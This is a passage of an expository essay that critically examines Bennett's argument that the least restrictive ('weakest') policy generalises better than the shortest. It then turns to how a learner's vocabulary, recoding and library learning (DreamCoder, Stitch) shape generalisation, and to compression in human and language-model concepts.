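where E_I is the set of available outputs and E_π the extension of the policy π. A correct policy therefore allows every correct output and no incorrect one. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, apply this to living things, treating an organism's body as the vocabulary and behaviour that keeps it alive as the correct outputs.

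A system learns by picking a policy that is correct for a small task, the "child". The policy generalises if it is also correct for a larger "parent" task, which has more inputs and includes all the child's correct outputs. Usually several policies are correct for the child, so the system needs a rule for choosing among them.

### What the proof counts

Let U be the set of statements that are not available outputs in the child task. The 2023 proof gives the probability that a policy generalises as

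2^|U ∩ E_π| / 2^|U|.

The denominator is the number of subsets of U, on the assumption that each is equally likely to be the set of additional correct outputs. The numerator is the number of those subsets that lie entirely within the policy's extension. All correct policies allow the same outputs in the child task, so a weaker policy must allow more statements outside that task. Each extra statement doubles the numerator, which makes the weakest correct policy the most likely to generalise.

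However, this calculation does not fit the definition of a correct policy, because it checks that the policy allows all the new correct outputs but not that it excludes the incorrect ones.

Bennett's two-program vocabulary shows the difference. If we leave out the empty statement, the child task could have the input {a} and one correct output, {a, b}. The policies {b} and {a, b} are both correct for this task, and {b} is weaker. The parent task adds the input {b}, which makes {b} a possible output that may or may not be correct.

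| Correct outputs in the parent task | Policy {b} | Policy {a, b} |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} only | Wrong, because it also allows {b} | Correct |
| {b} and {a, b} | Correct | Wrong, because it excludes {b} |

The formula gives the weaker policy a probability of 1 and the stronger one a probability of 1/2, but under the definition each policy is correct in one of the two cases.

In general, a policy allows exactly one set of outputs for any given set of inputs, so it is correct for exactly one task with those inputs. If all parent tasks are equally likely, every policy that fits the child has the same chance of fitting the parent. The 2023 and 2024 papers and the 2025 summary all define correctness by the equality above, and the later two rely on the earlier proof. As written, their definitions do not support the claim that weakness is optimal.

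### A theorem about compatibility

Bennett's 2026 paper says that his doctoral thesis "repaired and restated" the result for finite vocabularies. The paper also proves a version with a different standard of success, under which a policy only has to be compatible with future requirements. In each new context, the world demands a random non-empty set of outputs, and the policy succeeds if it permits all of them. If it permits a of the n possible outputs, its chance of success in that context is

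(2^a − 1) / (2^n − 1).

With three possible outputs, a policy that permits one of them has a 1/7 chance of succeeding, one that permits two has a 3/7 chance, and one that permits all three always succeeds. The chances multiply across new contexts, and among policies that fit the known contexts, the product is exactly proportional to weakness.

This theorem is sound. Its main limitation, which Bennett acknowledges, is that it does not penalise a policy for permitting extra outputs. A theorem about exact correctness would also have to specify which outputs are forbidden.

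The limitation matters greatly for prediction, because a policy in the theorem's language can set its permissions separately in each context. The weakest policy that fits the known contexts therefore permits every output in every other context. A spam filter of this kind would reproduce the labels of its training messages and accept either label for any new message. No future label could contradict it, but it would not tell the user whether a new message was spam. It would also be the shortest policy that fits, because statements in this language list the outputs they exclude.

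A weak policy can make useful predictions only if the vocabulary prevents it from treating every context separately. Fitting the known examples then also restricts what the policy allows in other contexts. In that case, much of the inductive bias comes from the vocabulary, and the learner uses a preference for weakness to choose among the policies that remain.

### Uniform tasks and No Free Lunch

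Bennett (2024) justifies the uniform distribution over tasks by saying that the environment is impartial between goals. Under that distribution, No Free Lunch theorems imply that all learners predict unseen labels equally well on average. The tie between policies under the exact definition of correctness is a similar result.

The compatibility theorem does not conflict with the No Free Lunch theorems, because those are about how well predictions match the right answer. A filter that accepts both labels makes no prediction, but it still gets a perfect compatibility score.

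Even with this more lenient standard, the advantage of weakness depends on how demands arise. Suppose there are three new contexts with seven possible outputs each. One policy permits one, one and seven outputs, and another permits two, three and three. The factors 2^a − 1, where a is the number of outputs permitted in a context, multiply to 127 for the first policy and 147 for the second, so the second is weaker. But if the demand is a single output in one context, chosen at random from the 21 combinations, the first policy is compatible with nine of them and the second with eight. Bennett acknowledges that pooling demands across contexts can reverse the ranking.

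Real demands are also unlikely to be uniform. Goldblum and colleagues found that real labels are far more compressible than random ones. If some outputs are much more likely than others, a policy that permits a few likely outputs can be compatible more often than one that permits many unlikely ones.

### Whether the shortest policy can differ from the weakest

To show that compression is unnecessary, the 2023 paper constructs a task and lists two correct hypotheses, the shorter {z} and the weaker {j, k}. But the list omits {j}, which is also correct. It is as short as {z}, and it is weaker than {j, k} because it contains less. One of the shortest hypotheses is therefore also the weakest. The example still shows that length alone may not identify the weakest hypothesis, since {z} and {j} are equally short, but it does not show that a learner ever has to choose a longer hypothesis to get a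 weaker one.

Bennett's definitions rule out such a conflict whenever every input has at least one correct output and the empty statement counts as a statement. Suppose two policies are correct. Combining either policy with any input gives an output that it allows. This output must be correct, so the other policy must allow it too. Anything that only one of the policies contains must therefore already be in every input, where it has no effect. The programs the two policies share then form a correct policy on their own. Repeating this for all the correct policies leaves one that is contained in all the others and is both the shortest and the weakest.

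Preferring shorter policies can conflict with preferring less restrictive ones if only complete descriptions count as outputs, because partial statements then no longer have to be correct. For example, suppose the one correct output in the known task has the features j, k and z, while one incorrect output has only j and another has only k. The policies {z} and {j, k} each pick out the correct output, but neither j nor k does so alone. If two unseen outputs have j and k but not z, the longer policy, {j, k}, allows three outputs in total, while {z} allows only one. Whether the two unseen outputs are correct depends on the task.

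### The experiment on binary arithmetic

The 2023 paper also compares the two preferences in an experiment on binary addition and multiplication. Each example is a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the result, so each operation has 16 strings. The learner saw 6, 10 or 14 of these strings. It used A* search, which finds the best solution without checking every candidate, to find a weakest and a shortest hypothesis that fitted them. It then had to fill in a missing bit in all 16 strings. A hypothesis generalised only if it reproduced the full set exactly. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each sample size.

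| Examples seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypotheses generalised at between 1.1 and 5 times the rate of the shortest. The 2024 paper and the 2025 summary call this a 110–500% "improvement", but 1.1 times the rate is only a 10% improvement. Both ends of the range come from trials with six examples, where successes were too rare for the ratios to be reliable. With 10 or 14 examples, the weakest hypotheses generalised two to three times as often as the shortest, a clear advantage.

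However, the shortest hypotheses were a weak baseline. With 14 examples, only two strings remain, and the shortest hypotheses did no better than guessing one missing bit in each, which would succeed about a quarter of the time. Their poor results count against only one measure of length in one logical notation. The experiment did not test a prequential code or a mixture that averages over many hypotheses, neither of which relies on a single shortest formula.

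The results also provide little evidence about large learned systems. With strings of eight bits, a computer can list everything that a hypothesis allows. A language model assigns some probability to every possible text, so in a literal sense it rules nothing out, and its weakness is the same whatever it has learned. Bennett notes this problem in the 2026 paper. Researchers would have to decide in advance which outputs count as permitted, for instance by setting a minimum probability, and that choice would affect the measured weakness.

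### Equal length without an abstraction layer

If simplicity does not cause generalisation, we still need to explain why simple hypotheses so often generalise well. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* tries to do this with two propositions about what Bennett calls an abstraction layer, the interpreter whose vocabulary determines which statements are possible.

According to the first proposition, all behaviours are equally simple if there is no abstraction layer, which means the vocabulary contains every possible set of states. For example, the programs a and b are both true in states 1 and 4. A full vocabulary also contains the program c = {1, 4}, which can replace them both. A single program can replace any statement in this way, however long, so every behaviour can have a length of one.

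But {c} and {a, b} are equivalent only in being true in the same states. Bennett's proof requires them to have the same extension, but {c} is a completion of itself and not of {a, b}, so their extensions differ. His 2026 paper notes that two statements with the same extension must be identical. In a world with four states and all 16 programs in the vocabulary, {c} has 248 completions and {a, b} has 124. Weakness, like length, therefore depends on how one writes the policy.

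Kolmogorov complexity would make some behaviours simpler than others, because it counts bits instead of programs. A world with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states, so specifying an arbitrary one takes n bits. Bennett's measure counts each program as one however large the vocabulary is, so a program that stood for an arbitrary list of a million spam messages could have a length of one. Under Kolmogorov complexity, most such lists have no short description.

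The proposition does show that a length measure that counts words depends entirely on the choice of vocabulary. The invariance theorem limits how much Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of machine, but Bennett's measure has no comparable limit, because adding one program to the vocabulary can reduce any statement's length to one.

### Simplicity as a confounded correlate

The second proposition is that with a finite vocabulary, weakness can confound simplicity and generalisation, making them correlate even if neither causes the other. Bennett's analogy is that people whom an ambulance picks up are more likely to die than others, but only because serious injuries lead to both. Similarly, if a vocabulary gives weak policies short forms, as in Bennett's example {a, b}, short policies will tend to generalise even though only their weakness matters.

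The proposition shows only that such vocabularies exist. Bennett argues that they might be common because engineers design programming languages to be versatile and natural selection favours adaptable organisms. His thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), adds a physical reason for vocabularies to be finite, the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of space can hold. A system with a small vocabulary that still needs weak policies must give those policies short forms. This explanation is plausible, but Bennett argues for it only briefly, gives no measurements, and describes part of it as speculation.

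Some correlation between shortness and weakness follows from the definitions alone, whatever evolution or engineers have done. A statement with k of the m programs in a vocabulary has at most 2^(m−k) completions, and exactly that many if all the programs are compatible. Each extra program therefore halves the largest possible weakness, so long statements cannot be very weak.

For the same reason, it is hard to say whether length or weakness matters for generalisation. If all programs are compatible, length completely determines weakness, and no experiment could separate their effects. To separate them, researchers would need hypotheses that differ in length but not in weakness, or the reverse. Mingard and colleagues changed how strongly small networks favoured simple functions, and this changed how well the networks generalised. Bennett could reply that it also changed the networks' weakness,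 which Mingard and colleagues did not measure.

Weakness can be converted into a description length. *Prime Successor Irreducibility* (2026) generalises weakness to count the pairs of things a hypothesis fails to tell apart. It relates this count, w, to a description length of roughly log₂ N − log₂ w, where N is the total number of possibilities. If a hypothesis leaves 64 of 1,024 possibilities open, the length is four bits, as in the PAC-Bayes calculation for an imprecise weight. Choosing the weakest hypothesis then means choosing the shortest description in a code that gives permissive hypotheses short codewords. Bennett's proposal would thus replace one code with another, and would still require a reason why the new code suits the tasks learners face.

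### Tests on neural networks

Few researchers other than Bennett have published on the claim. No one seems to have replied to the proofs in detail or independently repeated the arithmetic experiment, and the later tests are Bennett's own.

In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026), Bennett compares weakness with flatness. A trained network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights hardly affect its loss, and at a sharp one if they affect it a lot. Networks at flat minima tend to generalise better. But rescaling a network's weights can make its minimum look up to a hundred times sharper without changing any prediction, so Bennett concludes that flatness cannot be why they generalise better. He measured weakness, sharpness and simplicity in 100 networks with the same architecture and training method.

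On MNIST's handwritten digits, weakness had a rank correlation of 0.374 with generalisation, while simplicity had no detectable relationship with it. Sharper networks generalised slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.226, as the usual view predicts. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the correlation for weakness was 0.384, and simplicity was somewhat predictive too. Weakness was the best predictor, but a correlation of 0.374 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the networks' ranks. Results from two small image collections also cannot establish Bennett's conclusion that the effect of weakness is the same for every dataset.

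Bennett adds that on MNIST the generalisation advantage associated with batch size shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 training images to 0.02% with 60,000. He argues that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data is a confounder and not a cause. But a real cause of generalisation could also lose predictive power as data accumulate, because any inductive bias matters less when the data leave fewer hypotheses to choose from.

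The 2026 paper on freedom tests generative models trained with Explorative Modeling, a method developed by other researchers. For each training example, a model produces several candidates and learns only from the closest one. Across 144 training runs, using more candidates generally widened the range of outputs, until models produced all 12 possible ones. This shows that the method can increase weakness, but not that weakness improves generalisation.

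A further experiment used weakness to choose among trained models. In each of 30 artificial datasets, some of the 12 outputs were much more common than others during training, but all were equally common in the new data. For each dataset, Bennett chose one model by its score on data like the training data. He chose another from the models scoring within 3% of the best, using a measure based mainly on weakness. He gave each model eight attempts to match each new target. The model chosen for weakness succeeded 38.9% of the time on average, against 31.7% for the other, and did better in 29 of the 30 datasets.

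The design favoured weakness, because models that had kept rare outputs available did better on the new data. The selection method also had access to the new inputs, though not their labels, while the ordinary method did not. When Bennett compared only models with the same number of candidates and the same amount of training, the advantage fell from 7.2 percentage points to 0.6. Neither this experiment nor the one on training compared weakness with description length, so neither tests whether the weakest hypothesis generalises better than the shortest.

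## Whether a learner's vocabulary limits what it can represent

A limited vocabulary can help a learner make useful predictions, but it can also hold the learner back in three ways. The vocabulary may be unable to express a pattern, an earlier stage of processing may have discarded the distinction the pattern depends on, or the vocabulary may be able to express the pattern only at great length.

Bennett's vocabulary of two programs, a = {1, 2, 4} and b = {1, 3, 4}, allows four statements. One is true in all four states, one in states 1, 2 and 4, one in states 1, 3 and 4, and one in states 1 and 4. All four statements are true in both state 1 and state 4, so a learner with this vocabulary cannot state a rule that applies in one of those states and not the other, however much data or computing time it has.

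Suppose someone summarises the eight-week record of the shop that closes on Sundays by writing down only the number of closed days in each week: 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1. The summary discards which days the shop was closed, so a learner cannot work out from it that the shop closes on Sundays, even with a vocabulary that includes the days of the week. To work that out, the learner needs the original record or new observations.

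### One function in two encodings

David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, in its *Limitations* section, gives an example of a pattern that takes a long description in one vocabulary and a short one in another. Three features, x, y and z, are each 0 or 1. Three new features describe the same cases. The feature a is 1 if an odd number of x, y and z are 1, b is 1 if x and y differ, and c is 1 if y and z differ.

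| x | y | z | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row has a different combination of a, b and c, so the new features lose no information. To predict a, the learner has to look at only one of the new features, but it has to look at all three of the old ones, because changing any one of those changes a. A decision tree, which tests one feature at a time, needs seven tests with the old features and one with the new.

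The features x, y and z can equally well be defined in terms of a, b and c, since y, for instance, is 1 exactly when an odd number of a, b and c are 1. The definitions therefore give no reason to call x, y and z simpler or a, b and c contrived. Poole and Mackworth are not especially worried by this dependence on vocabulary. They argue that language has evolved to be useful and that people often choose a data format that suits a preference for simplicity. For example, some learning algorithms work well on an image stored as a grid of pixels but may fail on the same image in a format designed for gradual downloading.

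There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the eight rows. Decision trees can express all of them in either encoding, and the encoding only affects which labellings have small trees. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, can express only 104 of the 256 in each encoding, and the two sets differ. For example, it cannot compute a from x, y and z. The same change of features therefore shortens a description for the decision tree and lets the linear classifier express a new pattern.

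As with the decision tree, a new vocabulary changes the lengths of a universal computer's programs but not which patterns they can express, because a programmer can define any new term as a subroutine. By the invariance theorem, the length of the shortest program changes by at most a constant.

In Bennett's system, a vocabulary of m programs allows at most 2^m statements, because each program is either in a statement or not. A programming language also has a finite stock of symbols, but a program can repeat them in any order and be of any length. The choice of programs in Bennett's vocabulary matters as well as their number. In the world with four states, suppose the vocabulary has four programs, each false in exactly one state. Combining up to three of them can pick out any non-empty set of states, which is all that the full vocabulary of 16 programs can do.

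### Regularities that appear only after recoding

Real computers have limited memory and time, so a pattern with a very long description may be as inaccessible as one with no description. In *Trading Spaces*, Clark and Thornton (1993) argue that this happens constantly in learning. In one of their examples, a learner must predict a label from two numbers.

| First number | Second number | Label | Difference |
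|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first number doesn't help predict the label by itself, since each of its values occurs once with each label. The second helps a little, because the label is 1 in two out of three cases when the second number is 2 and in one out of three when that number is 1. If the learner replaces the two numbers with their difference, the rule becomes obvious: the label is 1 exactly when the difference is 1.

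Many learning methods look for such frequencies in their data. They do well when particular values go with particular labels and badly when the label depends on a relation between values. Parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones, is the extreme case. In the full set of four-bit strings, knowing any three bits still leaves both labels equally likely. Clark and Thornton trained networks of many designs on 12 of the 16 strings and tested them on the other four. The networks usually learned the training strings perfectly within 1,000 passes, but their error on the other four never fell much below chance. Clark and Thornton stress that a network may be able to represent a general solution and still fail to learn it.

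Relational rules are also common outside such puzzles. A simple robot that should approach small objects and avoid large ones has to compare how wide an object looks with how close it is, and standard methods generalised poorly on this task. Clark and Thornton's remedy is to learn in stages. They imagine a learner that is given the value and suit of each card in two poker hands and has to predict which hand wins. It can only calculate differences and check whether values are equal. It could build a detector for straights, in which each card is one higher than the last, and another for hands with two pairs. Once both detectors are part of its vocabulary, the learner can easily find the rule that a straight beats two pairs.

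Clark and Thornton doubt that any general method can find the right recoding, because there are infinitely many candidates. They think learners find useful recodings by luck, and that evolution, language and culture then preserve them. They conclude that many real regularities may remain unknowable to us because no convenient series of easier problems leads to them.

Newer networks can still fail in this way, as the Transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained on parity did on longer strings. There are infinitely many possible recodings, but the search can still succeed because a learner can try short ones first. If it already has subtraction, the difference between two numbers will be among the first it tries. How hard a recoding is to find therefore depends partly on how long it is in the learner's existing vocabulary.

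### Whether compression needs a language to start from

A learner that tries short recodings before longer ones needs a language in which to measure their length. *Compression Presupposes Its Object*, a 2026 essay submitted to the discussion site LessWrong, includes this point in its argument against the claim that intelligence is compression. The site automatically rejected the essay under its rule against AI-assisted writing. The author acknowledges using AI to frame and polish it, but the argument still deserves an answer.

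The essay accepts the theorems about compression and lists what each one assumes. Arithmetic coding needs a predictor, and Solomonoff's mixture needs a universal computer. For a learner with limited data, the choice of computer may be the difference between a brilliant framing of a problem and a mediocre one. No theorem specifies which predictor or computer to use, and the essay argues that compression can't determine what to compress.

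The essay supports this with stories about people who reframed a problem. When a teacher told the young Gauss to add the numbers from 1 to 100, he paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gave 50 pairs of 101, or 5,050. The essay argues that this pairing was not part of the task. King Solomon heard two women claim the same child and could not tell from their testimony who was right. He created new evidence by proposing to cut the child in two.

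The story about Gauss is weak support for the claim that a learner's vocabulary limits what it can represent. His shortcut amounts to the formula n(n + 1)/2, which uses only ordinary arithmetic, so a search for short programs could find it without new vocabulary. A program in a universal language can also define new terms and use them, so the search also optimises the choice of terms. The story about Solomon is a better example of a limit of compression, because he acted to get new data instead of redescribing the data he had, and compression does not choose actions.

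The essay is right that the process has to start with some language and some data. Ebtekar and colleagues say the language should be the one that a learner's existing information makes available, but the learner must still have that information beforehand. This need for a starting point is a good objection to the claim that compression is all there is to intelligence. It doesn't favour other accounts of learning over compression, since the No Free Lunch theorems imply that every successful learner starts with some bias.

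### Software and its interpreter

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that AI researchers who treat software as a mind and hardware as its body repeat René Descartes's mistake of holding that mind and body are separate substances. He calls this mistake computational dualism. Software does nothing without an interpreter, and what it does depends on the interpreter. The byte 01000001, for instance, stands for the letter A in a text file and for 65 in a list of numbers.

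Bennett writes the relationship as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the environment in which the system pursues its goals. Success depends on the software and interpreter together, f₂(f₁), so a claim about the intelligence of the software alone is subjective. His main evidence is Leike and Hutter's result that Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, is the most intelligent only if the measure of intelligence uses the same universal computer as AIXI.

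Bennett proposes describing the agent as part of its environment. The computer or body then supplies a finite vocabulary, and Bennett calls this layer a bottleneck on intelligence because it determines how unrestrictive a correct policy can be. The ideal vocabulary would contain every possible set of states. Bennett argues that no one can build a system with such a vocabulary, and that even a very large vocabulary could make tasks intractable. He infers that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than researchers have theorised.

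Bennett is right that the interpreter matters, but a claim about software is objective once the interpreter is specified. Researchers can measure how well a given program does on a given machine in a given environment. A universal computer can run an interpreter for any other computer, so software can make up for an inconvenient f₂ given enough memory and time. The body still limits which distinctions reach the learner, because software can't make up for a missing sensor. Simulating an infrared camera, for example, doesn't let a computer detect infrared light.

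The prediction about artificial general intelligence does not follow. It relies on Bennett's proof that the least restrictive policy generalises best, and that proof does not fit his definition of a correct policy. A finite limit can also be very high. If 300 programs are all compatible, they allow 2³⁰⁰ statements, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Learning new subroutines

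Some learners extend their own vocabulary. In library learning, a system writes programs for a series of tasks and turns recurring pieces into subroutines that later programs can use. A subroutine is worth adding only if it shortens the programs, in total, by more than the length of its own definition. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three short programs that all contain an expression of the form 3 + α × β. The table gives the number of symbols before and after that expression becomes a subroutine f(α, β), ignoring brackets and the markers that name each program's inputs.

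| | Without f | Symbols | With f | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 3 + (2 + 4) × 2 | 7 | f(2 + 4, 2) | 5 |
| Second program, applied to every x in a list | map (3 + 4 × (3 + x)) list | 9 | map f(4, 3 + x) list | 7 |
| Third program | 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)) | 9 | 2 × f(x, 2 + 1) | 7 |
| Definition of f | – | 0 | 3 + α × β | 5 |
| Total | | 25 | | 24 |

If each symbol takes four bits, the programs take 100 bits without the subroutine f. With f they take 76 bits, plus 20 for its definition, so f saves four bits overall. Each use saves eight bits, so two uses would save only 16, less than the definition takes, while a fourth would increase the overall saving to 12. The result is a two-part code, with the library as the model and the shortened programs as the data.

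The best-known system of this kind is *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020). It first searches for programs that solve its tasks. It then rewrites those programs to expose shared parts, and looks for the library of subroutines that minimises the combined length of the library and the rewritten programs. It also trains a neural network on past solutions and random programs to suggest which subroutines a new task will need.

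On 109 tasks involving lists of numbers, DreamCoder built a library of about 20 operations. One operation found the largest number in a list, and a later one used it to find the nth largest. With this library, DreamCoder took less than ten minutes to find a program that sorts a list in five calls. The same program takes 32 calls with the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. DreamCoder's original language could already express sorting, so the library only made the program short enough to find.

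A larger library also makes searching harder, because there are more options at each step. According to Ellis and colleagues, the difficulty is roughly the number of likely options raised to the power of the program's length. Ten options over 32 steps give 10³² programs to consider, while 30 options over five steps give only about 24 million.

Bowers and colleagues' system, Stitch, finds libraries of similar quality 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as DreamCoder's method, using about a hundredth of the memory. It builds subroutines piece by piece and abandons any partial subroutine that could not shorten the code more than the best one found so far. But Stitch compares only how programs are written, so it would not match 2 × 8 with 7 × 2 as examples of doubling unless another tool first reversed one of them.

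*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) applies a similar principle to a model that learns its basic operations by gradient training. The model explains an observation in a series of steps, and each extra step multiplies the explanation's error score by a fixed factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.1, for example, an extra step is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than about 9%. If every explanation had the same number of steps, the model would break simple events into tiny operations that it could seldom reuse. The penalty uses the number of steps as a stand-in for description length in bits.

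Library learners search systematically for the kind of recoding that Clark and Thornton thought learners find by luck. They still need some first tasks that are easy enough to solve, because they build subroutines from programs that already work. Choosing subroutines is also hard. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the single most useful subroutine is NP-complete even when programs are plain lists of symbols, so no known method is fast in every case.

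### Choosing a vocabulary for future tasks

DreamCoder and Stitch choose subroutines that shorten the programs they already have, which works well if future tasks resemble past ones. Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested whether people look further ahead. Sixty participants, 30 in each of two experiments, reproduced patterns on a 10-by-10 grid by combining a few basic shapes with operations such as adding, overlapping and reflecting. They could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" to reuse.

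In the first experiment, each new pattern extended an earlier one. In the second, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden component, and by design no pattern in a group was a shortcut to another. People took an average of 3.9 steps per pattern in the first experiment and 4.5 in the second. Without helpers, the patterns required 8.6 and 9.6 steps. A program that searched without saving helpers reached its computing limit on the seventh pattern of the first experiment and the ninth of the second.

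Hernandez Cano and colleagues then measured how much each set of helpers would shorten the solutions to all the patterns, including those still to come. In the first experiment, a method based on DreamCoder did about as well as people. In the second, people's helpers shortened the solutions more than those of the DreamCoder method or the language model GPT-5.2, and came close to the best choice in hindsight. The helpers that best compress past solutions are therefore not always the best for later tasks.

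The evidence that people plan for future tasks is less direct. The researchers kept the helpers that participants created most often, which removes individual mistakes, but DreamCoder's choices were not filtered this way. They also didn't build a learner that predicts future tasks, so they couldn't check whether it would create the same helpers as people.

### Abstraction and flexibility

New subroutines can only combine information that reaches the learner, so they can't restore a distinction that an earlier stage has discarded. Whitefield and Summerfield (2025), in *The Effect of Representational Compression on Flexibility Across Learning*, studied this problem in people and neural networks using an extra-dimensional shift task. The learner first sorts objects by one feature, such as colour, and then has to switch to one that did not matter before, such as shape. They varied the length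 of the initial training, expecting longer training to compress the learner's representation of each object.

Longer initial training made both people and networks less flexible, and networks that had compressed more had to reorganise their representations more after the change. Longer training could reduce flexibility for other reasons, such as a stronger habit of using the original rule. But when Whitefield and Summerfield also trained networks to reconstruct their inputs, the networks' representations kept more dimensions and the networks lost less flexibility. This is better evidence that compression was responsible, at least in the networks.

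The networks became less flexible but could still learn the new rule, because they received the complete input and could change how they processed it. The limit is absolute only if the stage that discards the information is fixed and the original data are gone. A learner that compresses losslessly avoids this limit. Schmidhuber's agent, for example, could search its stored history for a feature it had overlooked. Language models do not keep their training text in this way. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin and colleagues argue that training preserves only the information relevant to a model's objective.

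In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models discard distinctions that matter to people. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. People rated a robin a more typical bird than a bat, for example. The researchers compared these ratings with the internal vectors of more than 40 models, which had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters.

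They first sorted each model's vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. In each model's best layer, the groups scored about 0.55 for agreement with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60. The models did much worse on typicality. If a model's vectors reflected human judgements, the vectors for typical birds, such as "robin", would be closer to the vector for "bird" than those for less typical birds. For most models, the rank correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2.

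A low correlation shows only that the distance between two vectors does not reveal typicality. The model might still represent typicality in some other way and use it when answering a question about birds.

Shani and colleagues also scored each grouping by adding two quantities, where a lower score is better. The first is the number of bits of information you gain about which item it is by learning its group. For eight equally likely animals, this is one bit with two groups of four and two bits with four groups of two. The second is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, which tends to fall as the groups get smaller. All the models' groupings scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively and sacrifice nuance, whereas people keep "inefficient" concepts that allow more flexible reasoning.

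This comparison favours the models because the researchers formed the models' groups with k-means, which tries to minimise the same squared distances that count towards the score. People did not form their categories to suit a language model's vectors. Better scores also did not go with better performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as the correlation was only −0.20 and not statistically significant.

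Human concepts can look efficient by another measure. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky assessed colour naming with the information bottleneck, which weighs the complexity of a naming system against the relevant information it preserves. By this measure, human languages are close to optimal, and they range from simple systems to detailed ones. They also had language models repeatedly learn artificial colour-naming systems that started out random. The systems became more efficient, but only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range found in human languages, while the other models settled on simple systems. Shani and colleagues may therefore have found people's categories inefficient because those categories preserve distinctions that distances between a model's vectors do not capture.
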